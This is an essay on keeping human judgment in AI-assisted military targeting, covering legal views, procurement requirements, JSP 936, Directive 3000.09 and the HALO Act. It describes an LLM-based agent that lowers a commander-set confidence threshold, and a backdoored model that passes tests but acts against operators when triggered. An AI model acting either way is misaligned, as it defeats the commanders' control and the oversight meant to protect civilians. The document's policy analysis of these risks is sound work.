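Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* traces human decisions from software design to the battlefield. It points out that testing cannot predict every outcome, especially against an enemy who adapts. An enemy who learned that the software looked for white vans could paint their vans blue or send harmless white ones ahead.

Santoro responds by asking why one exhausted operator should handle a situation better than a model trained on extensive data, if the situation is too new even for the model. Santoro argues that predetermined rules matter most when intuition is most likely to fail. This reply works if the operator has only intuition, but it is much weaker if the operator has information the system lacks. For example, a liaison officer might call to report that a family has borrowed several white vans for a funeral. The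 operator then needs only to know about the funeral, not to reason better than the model. A designer could instruct the system to hold fire in unusual conditions, but the system will not detect that conditions are unusual if nothing in its sensor data distinguishes a funeral from an attack.

A built-in error also reaches every unit that uses the software. If one officer in ten wrongly believes that driving at dawn is suspicious, about five of 50 units will make that mistake, but all 50 will if they use a model that has learned the same rule. Just Security warns that unrepresentative training data can cause such systematic misidentification. Responsible Statecraft gives the example of American "signature strikes" in Pakistan and Yemen, which sometimes targeted people because they were males of military age in a particular town. A model trained on records of those campaigns could repeat the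 practice without anyone choosing to.

Defenders of design-stage control can answer that one correction repairs all 50 units, whereas someone would have to find and retrain the five officers. Software also repeats its mistakes in testing, which makes them easier to study. But the force must first discover the error, and until it does, all 50 units will keep repeating the same harmful mistake.

Santoro's monitor of patterns is supposed to catch such failures, but patterns take time to emerge. With the strict threshold, the software in the example flags about two vans a day. Suppose a fault triples the share of harmless vans it flags, from 1 to 3 per cent, raising the total to about four a day. One such day would be weak evidence of a fault, because a healthy system would flag four or more vans on nearly one day in five. After ten days, the software would have flagged about 41 vans instead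 of the expected 22, a difference that would be hard to overlook. If the force attacked every flagged van, it would by then have struck about 29 harmless ones, roughly 20 more than the design allowed for.

The monitor would not flag the other ten, because they are false positives that the force accepted when it chose the threshold, and they indicate that the system is working as intended. The people inside a van can be saved only if someone examines that particular van.

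### Judgment on the particular attack

The law of war raises the same problem of the individual van. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), holds that the rules on attacks presuppose human judgment about a specific context, and that people, not machines, must determine whether an attack is lawful. The user of an autonomous weapon does not know which object it will strike, so the commander must assess every possible strike in advance, for the whole area and time in which the weapon is active. The paper does not cover decision-support software.

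A commander could perhaps do this for a weapon that attacks only warships in an empty stretch of sea, because a warship is a military objective by nature and will still be one an hour later. A van becomes a military objective only through its use, purpose or location, and any of these can change before the strike. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) describes a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to purely civilian use before a weapon hits it. The ICRC therefore wants to restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature. Under that rule, designers could still build in the decision to fire at a missile, but they could not let a weapon attack a van on its own, whatever threshold they set.

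Sari agrees that the law requires a check of the particular target but thinks a machine may sometimes carry it out. A weapon that holds fire whenever its confidence falls below a set level can implement the legal presumption that a doubtful object is civilian. The level must be one that a reasonable commander would accept. Sari also finds a tension in the ICRC's position. If people must complete every legal assessment before activation, no autonomous weapon could be lawful, because nobody can assess a target that the weapon has not yet found. The ICRC itself does not draw that conclusion.

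This gives some legal support to Santoro's built-in threshold. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify a target, so Sari would normally require a person's involvement where that person could feasibly check the target more reliably than the machine. That requirement might not apply if the delay would destroy the military advantage.

Proportionality is a further difficulty, because nobody can estimate the harm to bystanders before knowing which van the weapon will attack and where. Sari sees three options. The weapon can send its sensor data back to a person, assess proportionality itself, or break off when it detects a risk to civilians. Nearly everyone agrees that current AI is poor at assessing proportionality. Breaking off the attack is a good example of design-stage control, but a weapon built to do this would hardly ever fire on a busy road.

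### Who answers for the mistake

A commander who bombs a building that turns out to be a school can face consequences. Santoro asks who should face them if an AI system chose the building, and answers that everyone in the chain bears some responsibility, though not the same kind. Armed forces already distinguish honest mistakes from negligence and intentional wrongdoing. An engineer who followed established procedures in good faith is less culpable than one who ignored a known fault, and a procurement officer who evaluated the system rigorously is less culpable than one who did not.

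This assigns blame fairly, but it isn't yet a working legal system. Military justice does not ordinarily cover a company's engineers, and Santoro acknowledges that institutions would have to extend the existing rules to the new roles. Kahn expects armed forces to do so, as they already assign responsibility when ships run aground or aircraft crash. An article from NDU Press (2020), the National Defense University's publisher, recommended that armed forces address the problem throughout development, acquisition and use.

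It is harder to hold people accountable for mistakes in training a model when the deaths come years later, because by then the engineer may have changed jobs and the buyer may have retired. Laurie Blank, a law professor cited by Responsible Statecraft, calls this "temporal accountability collapse". *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026) warns that leaders may also feel less responsible. It compares AI to "a kind of moral car wash", in which confidence scores and procedures make violence seem technically authorised rather than the leader's own act. It recommends reasserting the responsibility of human command.

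The threshold example suggests that control at the design stage could make responsibility clearer if the force records who chose the setting. A commander who signs for the strict threshold has seen the test results and knows to expect about ten false positives in every 1,000 vans. That commander bears a heavier responsibility than an operator who misjudges one van, because the commander knowingly accepted a rate of error. Some officials may prefer not to have that rate in writing. If nobody signs, the engineer can blame the buyer, the buyer can blame the commander, and the commander can blame the software.

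### What the operator knows, and how long the operator has

People can defend approval at the moment of attack without believing that soldiers have better instincts than machines. The Cove's article about the officer with ninety seconds to authorise a strike proposes a short script for the legal adviser. Its questions include whether the target is lawful on the evidence the force holds "independent of the AI" and what the commander would ask with ten more seconds. The article would also require a second officer to authorise some strikes recommended by AI, such as those with high expected civilian harm, and it reminds officers that they can refuse.

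A human reviewer with new information can reduce false positives and false negatives together, which adjusting the threshold cannot do. Suppose the force in the van example uses the loose threshold and sends all 116 flagged vans to a reviewer, who has a live drone feed, a telephone line to the checkpoints and five minutes for each van. If the reviewer correctly clears 90 of the 98 harmless vans and wrongly clears one of the 18 hostile ones, 17 hostile and eight harmless vans remain flagged. The strict threshold would miss more hostile vans and flag more harmless ones.

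Without the drone feed and the telephone, the reviewer has only the software's scores. Rejecting the lowest-scoring vans would amount to applying a stricter threshold by hand, probably less consistently than the software would. Santoro is right about this reviewer. Extra time would not help much, because the reviewer would have nothing new to look at.

Time is the other limit. A van travelling at 50 kilometres an hour covers the last 500 metres to a checkpoint in 36 seconds, too little for the five-minute review. The force must then rely on earlier choices, which could include a barrier that stops vehicles farther away and gives the reviewer those five minutes. In planned strikes, such as the one that hit the school in Minab, the stakes can be just as high even though a reviewer has days to obtain a recent photograph. Santoro tends to argue as if high stakes and short deadlines came together.

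The two positions are therefore compatible for much of targeting. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute distinguishes "prior control", exercised before a problem arises, from "real-time control", and says that control emerges from the work of several people over time. Just Security similarly considers operators the final safeguard, even though they are perhaps the actors with the least control. Relying on planning alone is less convincing, and Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) criticise the Dutch "wider loop" approach as overly permissive for this reason.

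Evidence about information and time would not settle all of the disagreement. In a later article summarised by the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO, 2025), Davidovic argues that policymakers must decide why they want people involved before deciding where to involve them. A force that cares only about safety can compare error rates, but someone who believes that human dignity requires a person to decide each death will object to an autonomous weapon even if it makes fewer mistakes.

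In *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, Davidovic (2026) suggests that neither early nor late control may be enough for agents built on large language models that combine battlefield data and manage sensors. It is unclear how far armed forces already use such agents. A commander might tell one to find out which of several trucks is carrying a hostage. The agent would set its own intermediate goals, choose which sensors to use and decide when to consult a person. If its memory included a case where tree shade changed a vehicle's apparent colour, it might also accept a lower level of confidence.

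That last step would undo a threshold the commander had chosen. Davidovic concludes that neither the developer's intentions nor the commander's would adequately explain the outcome, so judgment before deployment is too remote. Final approval doesn't solve the problem either. Davidovic compares the approving officer to a prosecutor who charges an innocent person because the police left out a video that supports the suspect's alibi. The police's selection of evidence explains the charge, even though the prosecutor signed it.

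Davidovic's remedies include new methods of testing and parts of the system that the language model cannot reinterpret. A force could put the van threshold in one of those parts so the agent could not lower it. But the agent would still choose much of the evidence that determines each van's score.

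## Requirements, contracts and tests that would keep intervention points

A supplier can stop an AI agent from lowering a commander's threshold by putting that threshold in a part of the system the agent cannot change. Suppliers have little reason to do this, or to add a button for holding a doubtful nomination and a link to the original footage, unless the buyer asks. Researchers, lawyers and one defence ministry have worked out ways for buyers to ask for such features. Most of these methods protect the operator indirectly, by giving an official an earlier chance to change or refuse the purchase.

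### Before the tender

Goussac and Boulanin want officials to start by asking whether the force needs AI at all, and whether it could realistically use the system within its legal obligations and resources. A planner who wants 1,000 nominations a day would then have to say who will check them. If only three people will, officials can ask for fewer nominations or find more reviewers before a supplier has designed anything. Early talks with suppliers can help because officials have to explain what they want the product for, but Goussac and Boulanin warn that industry can also use them to shape the requirement.

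They recommend that governments publish what they expect of suppliers, including acceptable error rates, confidence thresholds, documentation and testing protocols. A company that knows this before designing a screen can include a hold button at almost no cost, whereas adding one to a finished product could mean reworking how the software stores and passes on nominations. Britain has begun to publish its expectations. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, the country's Defence AI Centre published a handbook this year that indicates how the Ministry of Defence expects suppliers to design AI and what evidence they should provide.

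The buyer also needs its own way to test what suppliers promise, either by employing experts or paying outside evaluators it trusts. An official who has only the supplier's figures may have full authority to refuse delivery but lack the evidence to justify it, like a reviewer who sees only the software's own score. Goussac and Boulanin also want clear responsibilities, including for how test results reach the people who decide. Suppose a tester finds that officers overlook a warning on the screen and reports it to a programme manager with a deadline next week. If the rules require a named official outside the programme to read the results and sign for acceptance, someone without that deadline can still stop the delivery.

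The Dutch government launched the Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (GC REAIM) in 2023. The commission's report, *Responsible by Design* (2025), calls for legal and ethical compliance from the earliest stage of development, both in the AI system and in the institutions that use it, such as armed forces. Buyers could easily neglect the institutions. Even if a supplier delivers a screen that shows every source, only the armed force can decide how many officers will sit in front of it. The governments at the next summit on military AI "take note" of the report in a text published by the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs, but the text doesn't commit any of them to follow it.

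### Turning principles into requirements

A principle such as "human control" has to be turned into specific statements before anyone can test it. *Dimensions of Autonomous Decision-making* (Stumborg, Roh and Rosen, 2021), a study by the research organisation CNA for the US Office of Naval Research, collects 565 "risk elements" from hundreds of documents by supporters and opponents of autonomy in weapons. It phrases each one as a question that a requirements writer can turn into a "shall" statement. (This is Mark Rosen, not the Brianna Rosen who co-wrote the IAPS memo.)

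One question is whether a person can change the conditions on an action delegated to the machine. As a requirement, this might read: "The system shall let the operator change the conditions on a delegated action at any time before the action is complete." A tester can delegate an action, try to change its conditions and record what happens. Other questions are whether operators will lose the skills they need to take over from the system, whether they can turn it off if it raises too many false alarms, and whether the buyer used a waiver to skip testing.

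Turning these questions into contract requirements is harder than it appears from the study. One of the study's questions is whether the rate of false positives is below a "previously defined and acceptable value". A contract has to state that value and, as with the white vans, no checklist can supply it.

The programme manager would discard the questions that don't apply and sort the rest into "threshold" requirements, which the system must meet, and "objective" requirements, which are desirable. If the system cannot meet a threshold requirement with the money available, the manager must find more money, relax the requirement and accept the risk, or halt the programme. When money runs short, the manager can quietly drop an objective requirement, leaving the risk to the commander who receives the system. A hold button is therefore much more likely to be kept if it is a threshold requirement.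 Stumborg and colleagues concede that nobody can use every element in every situation. At an hour each, the 565 questions would take one person 14 weeks.

American rules for buying software leave much of this to the programme office. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (Lugo and Davis, 2026) works through an imaginary purchase of software that combines imagery, radar and signals intelligence and recommends targets to a person. It follows the planning phase of the Software Acquisition Pathway, the Pentagon's main procedure for buying software, and rates the rules' support on five subjects as explicit, partial or absent. Only testing was rated explicit, and that rating depended on supplementary guidance from the Pentagon's AI office.

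The guidance was rated partial on human oversight because it discusses accountability and intended use but does not set up a review that a programme could fail for poor oversight, or standard criteria for passing one. A programme office could apparently complete all its planning documents without specifying what a reviewer will see. One analyst made all the ratings, and another might have rated some differently, but the result is consistent with GAO's survey of Pentagon AI projects.

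### Bids and contracts

Once the requirements exist, the buyer has to decide how much they count against price and performance. Anke Allenhöfer, lead counsel at a defence technology company, proposes two types of criteria in the Lieber Institute's *Governing Responsible Military AI Through Defense Procurement* (2026). Mandatory criteria would break compliance with the law of war into items that an evaluator can verify, and the buyer would exclude any product that failed. Bids would earn extra points for traceability, explainability, robustness and auditability.

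The effect of a bid's traceability score depends on its weight. Suppose one bid scores 90 out of 100 for price and performance and 40 for traceability, while a rival scores 80 and 90. If traceability counts for 10 per cent, the first bid wins by 85 to 81. At 20 per cent, the rival wins by 82 to 80. Unless traceability carries enough weight, a supplier can make up for a poor score with a lower price. A reviewer's ability to hold a nomination should be a mandatory criterion, because no price should make up for its absence.

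Allenhöfer would also use the contract to keep control after delivery, by requiring the supplier to cooperate with repeated legal reviews and make requested changes. An update that changed the system beyond a certain point would trigger a new review, so an official could stop a harmful version before reviewers have to work with it.

Someone has to define when an update requires a new review. For example, a force could keep a fixed set of 1,000 old target nominations and require a new review if an update replaces more than four of the 40 that the software ranks highest. A supplier could avoid the review by splitting one large update into five small ones that each replace three entries, for a total of 15. The force can prevent this by comparing every version with the last one its lawyers reviewed, rather than with the previous version.

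Allenhöfer wants the company's lawyers, ethics staff and engineers to examine the design together at fixed checkpoints, such as when the requirements become final, at the architecture review and before testing for deployment. Someone more senior would have to settle any remaining conflict before development continued. At the first checkpoint, a lawyer might ask whether a rejected nomination disappears or turns up in a colleague's queue, while the design is still easy to change. But the lawyer works for a company that wants to deliver on time, so a buyer would have more reason to trust these checkpoints if the contract let it read the record of the disagreements.

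Rosen and Anderson-Samways want a Pentagon-wide acquisition standard for decision support systems. The systems would have to resist manipulation and reliably follow the intent of commanders and operators. They might also have to produce reasoning traces, which are written accounts of the steps leading to a recommendation, and suppliers would declare any limits on how far people can interpret the system. The traces would have to be "faithful", meaning they reflect what actually produced the recommendation. A tester could partly check this by removing one source and seeing whether the recommendation and the stated reasons change together.

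A readable trace would probably help investigators more than reviewers, since explanations can make wrong advice more persuasive. Two of the memo's other proposals protect reviewers more directly. The force would name one accountable person for each engagement that involves such a system, and operators would carefully review every AI-generated target at each stage of the targeting cycle. Those reviews would restore separate checks that software tends to merge, but they would take much of the time the software saves.

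The memo also describes a threat that no acceptance test can rule out. Someone could tamper with a model so that it behaves normally during testing but acts against its operators' intent when a particular trigger appears. Testing alone would give a buyer no protection against such a model, which is a reason to keep a well-informed reviewer even after a system has passed.

### Britain's directive

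Britain already has binding internal rules of this kind. The Ministry of Defence's directive JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), covers the whole life of a system and expressly includes decision support. It uses "must" for actions that are compulsory for staff and "should" for recommended good practice.

Several of the compulsory rules protect intervention points. Project teams must involve users in developing and testing the system, including its updates. They must analyse which functions belong to people and which to the AI in every mode of operation, and make sure people remain in control of the effects. If the context of use changes, they must re-examine how people exercise control. After an update, testers must check the old behaviour as well as the new, so a version that finds more missile launchers but is worse than before at recognising ambulances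 ought to fail.

The two rules that most directly affect the information a reviewer has are only recommendations, so a project under pressure could consider both without following either. The team "should" identify alternative sources of information, and where they come from, when AI gives an operator advice. A relevant expert "should" make additional checks on AI output that supports important or risky decisions.

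The ministry rates each project's ethical risk to decide who must approve it. The most serious cases go to one of its top officials or, exceptionally, to ministers, and the rest are decided at lower levels. The rating is based on residual risk, which is the risk that remains if all the safeguards work as intended. For a target-nomination tool, a main safeguard is the human reviewer. If a project team assumes that reviewers will catch most errors when they will have only 20 seconds for each nomination, the project gets a lower rating and may never reach the senior official who would have questioned that time limit. The ministry could correct this by requiring evidence from a trial before a team may count human review as a safeguard.

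The directive also lets teams argue that a system is acceptable because its risk is no greater than when people did the work. That standard is reasonable for planning a truck's route, but a targeting tool could meet it for each nomination and still cause more wrong strikes if the force used it to attack more targets.

The ministry's cover note calls the directive an "aiming point" because many of the supporting tools do not exist yet. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* makes a similar criticism of the directive's rule that staff monitor performance "at an appropriate rate", which has not yet become a concrete contract term. A system that tested well can fail six months later as conditions change or enemies adapt. A usable term might require the supplier to help measure the error rate every 30 days and after each update, and let the force suspend the tool if the rate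 exceeds an agreed limit.

### Legal weapons reviews

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the law of war, requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". This requirement for a legal weapons review binds only parties to the protocol. The United States is not a party, but the Pentagon reviews weapons under its own policy. Lawyers can find a weapon unlawful or clear it subject to limits. For example, they might approve a target-nomination tool for fixed military sites but rule out its use for nominating individuals. The review therefore gives humans a chance to intervene during the purchase, and its conditions can preserve later intervention points.

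It is unclear whether the treaty's review requirement applies to decision-support systems, because the treaty leaves its key terms undefined. Rosen and Anderson-Samways would make the review mandatory by treating such systems as a "means or method of warfare". One argument for their view is that a force that lets software choose which buildings its staff consider has changed how it fights, even if the bombs are the same. Another is that excluding the software would let a force avoid the review by buying the parts of a targeting chain separately.

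One argument against legally reviewing every program that contributes to targeting is that maps, spreadsheets and satellite feeds also influence which targets a force attacks, and nobody treats them as methods of warfare. If lawyers had to review every such program, and repeat the review whenever one changed, they would have less time for the systems most likely to kill the wrong people.

A sensible test for whether software needs legal review would be whether people rebuild its conclusion from the original sources before anyone acts on it. If an analyst uses a program to find footage and then writes the target nomination independently, the program is close to a search engine. If the program's ranking and coordinates go straight into a strike plan, it helps select targets, and lawyers should review it however the buyer has labelled it. Because the test depends on how a force uses a program,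 a review would also be needed when a technical team connects two existing products.

Even a mandatory review might achieve little if lawyers checked only whether the software can be used lawfully, because a careful officer with enough time can use almost any decision-support tool lawfully. To protect an intervention point, the lawyers would need to know how many nominations each officer will receive and what the officer will see. The supplier holds some of that information, and Goussac and Boulanin recommend that contracts require suppliers to share the documents lawyers need.

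### A specimen set of requirements

The requirements below are illustrative, and all the numbers are invented. They are for a tool that nominates fixed sites for planned strikes, where a force has days to decide. They would not suit a ship's defence against missiles.

| Requirement | What it protects | How to test it | How someone could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Minimum review time.** The tool shall not accept an approval until the reviewer has had the file open for ten minutes. A named commander may shorten this and must record why. | Time | Try to approve early, then check the recorded times in a busy exercise | Open ten files at once and let all the clocks run; grant the exception every day |
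| **Sources and missing data.** The tool shall show each source with its date and origin, and list what it lacks, such as imagery from the past 30 days. | Information | Plant files with old or deleted sources, and see whether the tool flags them and officers notice | Bury the important warning among 30 routine ones |
| **Independent second source.** No nomination shall advance until a person has attached evidence that the tool did not use and that does not come from the same original record. | Information from outside the machine | Submit two databases that copied the same wrong address; the tool and staff should reject the second | Attach a differently worded report of the same intercepted call |
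| **Logging.** The tool shall record its version, what was on the screen, and every approval, refusal and change. The force shall keep the log. | The ability to find and repair a failed step | Ask people who were not there to reconstruct 20 decisions from the log alone | Paste the same reason into every entry; never read the log |
| **Manual fallback.** With the tool switched off, the unit shall produce ten complete nominations a day for two days, to the usual standard. | A real alternative to accepting the output | Switch the tool off without notice twice a year | Announce the date, borrow analysts or pick easy targets |
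| **Limit per reviewer.** The tool shall send each reviewer no more than 40 nominations in an eight-hour shift. | Time and attention | Feed in 200 nominations and check that the surplus waits | Combine ten buildings in one nomination; count untrained staff as reviewers |

Some of these tricks are simple to prevent. The review clock can run only while the reviewer has that file open, and each building can count as a separate nomination. An auditor can report how often commanders shorten the review, since shortening it for half of all nominations would make the exception normal practice. Ensuring that two sources are independent is much harder. Software can compare file histories, but it may take an experienced analyst to recognise that two agencies are relying on the same informant.

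The requirements also depend on one another. Forty nominations at ten minutes each take six hours and 40 minutes, which leaves 80 minutes of the eight-hour shift for breaks and difficult cases. If the limit rose to 60 nominations, a reviewer would need ten hours and would have to break one rule to satisfy the other.

Anyone who accepts Santoro's case for design-stage control would probably also require the tool to record who chose its confidence threshold and which test results that person had seen. This requirement costs very little and works even when nobody has time for a second look, so it is worth including whether or not Santoro is right.

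All six requirements govern the process, and a reviewer can meet them without paying attention. A buyer could add a requirement about results, such as that reviewers using the tool must catch at least 80 per cent of planted errors while refusing no more than 5 per cent of correct nominations. Airport security uses a similar method, in which software inserts fake weapons into X-ray images to test whether screeners notice them. A force that planted errors during real operations would need a reliable block to prevent anyone from striking a planted target.

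Such a trial takes a lot of work. If reviewers catch 40 of 50 planted errors, their true catch rate could plausibly be from about 69 to 91 per cent. If they catch 160 of 200, the range narrows to about 74 to 86 per cent. If one nomination in 20 is wrong, testers need 4,000 nominations to include 200 errors, which takes 100 shifts at 40 per shift. Testers could save time by making half the nominations wrong, but reviewers would then probably check more carefully than they do in service.

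Suppliers can also improve a test result by choosing the questions. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a study of AI in civilian public services, found that leaving out disputed questions raised the reported accuracy. Suppose a tool correctly classifies 76 of 80 clear sites and 10 of 20 sites that experts disagree about. Its overall accuracy is 86 per cent, but the supplier can report 95 per cent by dropping the disputed sites, where a force most needs a reviewer. The buyer should therefore choose the test cases itself and keep them from the supplier until the test.

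### Costs and missing evidence

The largest drawback of the specimen requirements is the staff they need. At 40 nominations per reviewer per shift, a force needs 25 reviewers to handle 1,000 nominations a day. It could produce fewer nominations instead, but a commander in a major war may have good reasons to reject both options. Seeking a second source can take longer than the review itself if it means waiting for a drone, and the target may move in the meantime. A force that misses an enemy rocket launcher may lose its own soldiers or civilians it was protecting.

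Clear requirements can also save time. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) proposes that American defence projects tie each claim about a system to specific evidence. It attributes slow adoption partly to uncertainty about testing and requirements. A supplier who knows what evidence the buyer wants can collect it during development. Most of the time saved is in contracting, however, and will not shorten a ten-minute review.

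Testing and documentation raise prices and may drive away bidders. JSP 936 requires suppliers to demonstrate their competence, which for safety-related products includes suitable people, processes and experience. An established arms company will find this easier than a start-up with a better product. A large supplier may also prefer to lose a sale to a small country rather than build a special version. Allenhöfer argues that suppliers will adopt the same standards for all their products if several major buyers ask for them. That seems unlikely while the Pentagon's criteria reward speed rather than ease of human review.

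Secrecy limits what a government can publish. If an enemy learned that a tool holds back any target nomination without imagery from the past 30 days, it could try to hide its sites for a month. A ministry can avoid this by publishing the type of requirement and giving the number only to cleared bidders. Suppliers may also refuse to show how a model works, to protect their own secrets. Testers can still plant errors and measure the output without seeing the code, but they will have more trouble finding out why a system failed.

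Few people are available to do any of this testing. Knack, Shute and Ashurst (2026), in *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security*, found that Britain has limited supply of and demand for AI assurance services. Contract requirements would create demand, and more companies might then train testers, but the first projects would have to compete for the few existing ones. Shared facilities can help, such as Britain's AI Model Arena, which went live in March 2026 according to Hogan Lovells' *AI in defence*. But the Arena compares models, and a force would still have to test how they perform when its own officers use them.

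The most serious weakness of all these proposals is that nobody has shown they work. None comes with a comparison between forces that used such clauses and forces that did not. Lugo and Davis explain that such evidence is scarce because it takes years to collect, each programme adapts the rules to its own circumstances, and researchers may not get access to the records. The case for the specimen requirements therefore rests on experiments with simpler tasks and on accidents in which a missing feature, such as the altitude display on the Vincennes, seems to have mattered.

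A force could test some of these requirements fairly cheaply before writing them into every contract. In an exercise, it could give two groups of officers the same tool and planted errors, and require only one group to find a second source. If that group caught no more errors than the other, the force could drop the requirement and use the reviewers' time for something else.

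## Laws and directives on human judgment in weapon design

A military can leave a second-source requirement out of its next contract when money or time runs short, even if it finds the requirement useful. A directive binds every programme office in a defence ministry, and a statute also binds the ministry's leaders, who could otherwise rewrite the directive. The United States has had a directive on autonomy in weapons since 2012, and in the summer of 2026 members of Congress introduced several bills that would turn parts of it into law.

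### Directive 3000.09

The directive requires the Pentagon to design autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use ...". Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service explains that a person must assess the surroundings and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then operate without manual control. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) quote Sayler's reading with approval in *The NDAA*, a commentary on the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual American defence law.

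The word "appropriate" lets the amount of judgment vary with the weapon and the situation, which is sensible because a ship under missile attack has much less time to decide than a patrol watching a road. But this flexibility also makes the standard hard to test. A commander who approved each strike on a white van and one who sent a munition to hunt white vans for an hour could both claim to have exercised appropriate judgment. The phrase has never had a clear definition, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

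The directive also requires only that the design allow human judgment. A weapon with a good display and a working abort button could comply even if its operators had so many targets that they never used either.

Senior officials review an autonomous weapon twice. Before formal development, three of them must approve it: the Under Secretaries of Defense for Policy and for Research and Engineering, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Before the military uses it in operations, the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment replaces the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering on the panel. Officials can intervene in the purchase at both reviews, and the first takes place while the design is still cheap to change.

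The directive exempts four groups of weapons from these reviews:

- semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode;
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend crewed bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks and engage only objects;
- supervised autonomous weapons that protect unmanned vehicles and vessels in the same way;
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment.

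Under the first exemption, a weapon that finds and ranks targets but waits for its operator to choose among them does not need review by the senior officials, no matter how little the operator can see.

The directive governs weapon systems, so it does not cover decision support. If an attack drone's onboard software ranks three trucks and the operator picks one, the design standard applies because the drone is a semi-autonomous weapon. If the same software ranks the trucks on a laptop at headquarters and an officer sends the coordinates to an artillery unit, the standard does not apply to the software, even though the officer relies on the ranking just as much.

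The Pentagon can also skip the reviews if it has an urgent military need. Any of the reviewing officials can request a waiver, and the Deputy Secretary of Defense decides. Since the authorization act for 2026, the Pentagon has had to notify Congress within 30 days of granting one, with its reasons and the expected duration. Basumallik and colleagues point out that the rule doesn't require another notice if a waiver outlasts its expected duration.

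It is unclear whether the Pentagon revised the directive in 2026. On 5 June, the presidential memorandum NSPM-11 ordered an update within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. There seems to be no public report of a new version. The Pentagon has to brief the defence committees within 30 days of any change, but the briefing does not have to be public.

### What the HALO Act would require

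Senator Adam Schiff introduced the U.S. Senate's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026), or HALO Act, on 8 June. Much of it would put the directive's rules into law, but several clauses go further. The bill calls for interfaces that "require" a designated commander to exercise "ultimate discretion, judgment and control", whereas the directive calls for a design that allows judgment.

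The bill defines this commander as the highest-ranking officer in the chain of command with authority over the weapon. That could be a general in charge of a whole region, who is easy to hold accountable but unlikely to know anything about a particular target. If the force struck 1,000 targets in a day, as it did in Iran, the general could not examine each one. The bill therefore lets the commander answer for a "class of engagements", which is realistic but again requires judging many targets at once.

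Every covered weapon would have to complete its attacks within a designated period and area, and against a designated set of targets. These limits would be built into the weapon's design, and it could not widen them without explicit human authorization. A munition permitted to search four square kilometres for 20 minutes would have to stop when that time ran out, even if it had just detected a launcher.

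The bill would require the commander to carry out an "independent review and analysis" before a weapon attacked a target outside the authorized set. This is the closest the bill comes to requiring information that the weapon did not supply. But it does not specify what the review must be independent of, so a commander might comply by rereading the weapon's own sensor data.

The weapon would have to record target selection data, the logic behind its decisions and its operators' actions in enough detail for someone to check afterwards whether the attack complied with the rules. The clause does not expressly cover what was on the operator's screen, so an investigator might still be unable to tell whether a warning was visible.

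**Termination and feedback.** Trained operators would need clear procedures to activate, stop and disable every function. A weapon that could not stay within its limits would have to stop attacking until people found out what went wrong. The system would also have to report on the "quality and sufficiency" of its data in or near real time. If a system like Maven had to meet that rule, its makers would find it hard to justify a screen that hid the age of a target file.

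The bill bars an armed unmanned vehicle that has lost its communications link from selecting and attacking targets that an authorized operator had not already selected. If jamming cut the signal, a drone could finish attacking the truck its pilot had marked but could not switch to another. The wording leaves a loophole because the ban covers individual targets, specific groups, and also "general classes or specific types of targets" that nobody had selected beforehand. An operator who had selected "tanks" as a class before launch could therefore argue that the drone may attack any tank it finds after losing contact. Yet under another provision of the bill, a type of tank is too broad to count as a "specific target group".

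**Joint approval.** The bill would require the same officials as the directive to jointly verify that a weapon meets the rules, before formal development and again before fielding. It gives them no power to waive the reviews for urgent need. A new version would need both reviews again if its algorithms, missions, surroundings or targets differed materially from those the officials had approved. The bill keeps all four of the directive's exemptions but narrows the second. A weapon that defends a base or ship would need a review if it could fire into a densely populated area or at essential civilian infrastructure, as a battery beside an airport could. The officials would then have to certify that the weapon can distinguish military targets from civilians there.

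The bill comes closest to addressing nominal approval in its testing requirements. The Pentagon would have to test every covered weapon under realistic conditions, whichever procurement procedure it used. These tests "may include" checking whether operators have enough time to exercise judgment and can reject recommendations. Because these checks are optional, a programme office could test whether a weapon recognises tanks in fog without ever testing whether its operators notice when it is wrong.

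The act would take effect 180 days after becoming law, and the Pentagon would then have another 180 days to review weapons already in use. It would have to "immediately" stop using any that failed, but under the same clause it would also have to provide any justification for continuing to use them until they are fixed. The Pentagon would probably use the second requirement to avoid the first.

### Whether it covers planning software

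The HALO Act's list of functions seems to describe Maven, which recommends targets and courses of action to support decisions about force. But the bill's rules apply to those functions only when a weapon system performs them, and the bill does not define "weapon system". It expressly excludes systems that are not weapon systems and exempts any system whose "sole purpose and outcome" is to identify potential targets.

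The army in the earlier example, which bought three products separately, could connect them to the artillery gun, remove the analyst's check and have no system to which the act clearly applies. The detection software only labels vehicles, so the identification exemption would probably cover it even if someone considered it part of a weapon. The planning software and the data link do not fire anything, and the gun, which does, uses no AI.

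The act probably does not cover stand-alone planning software. Horowitz and Kahn do not regard targeting software as a weapon system, and the Pentagon, which would first decide how to classify its own products, would have a strong incentive to choose the reading that spared it extra work. One could reasonably argue the opposite. Maven sends fire orders to artillery units automatically once a person approves a target, so the software and the guns could count together as one semi-autonomous weapon system. Bondar and Mande's view that a definition should follow what a system does would support this. Even then, the software would count as semi-autonomous and escape the joint approval.

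The bill's definition of an autonomous weapon can also be too broad. The directive calls a weapon autonomous if it can select and engage targets by itself, while the bill requires only that it can "identify, select, or engage" them. Read literally, the bill would make a missile launcher autonomous if its sight recognised tanks, even if a soldier chose every target. The bill also says a semi-autonomous weapon may identify potential targets, so the launcher would fall into both categories. Tan's test would avoid this problem because it depends on who makes the judgment about the target.

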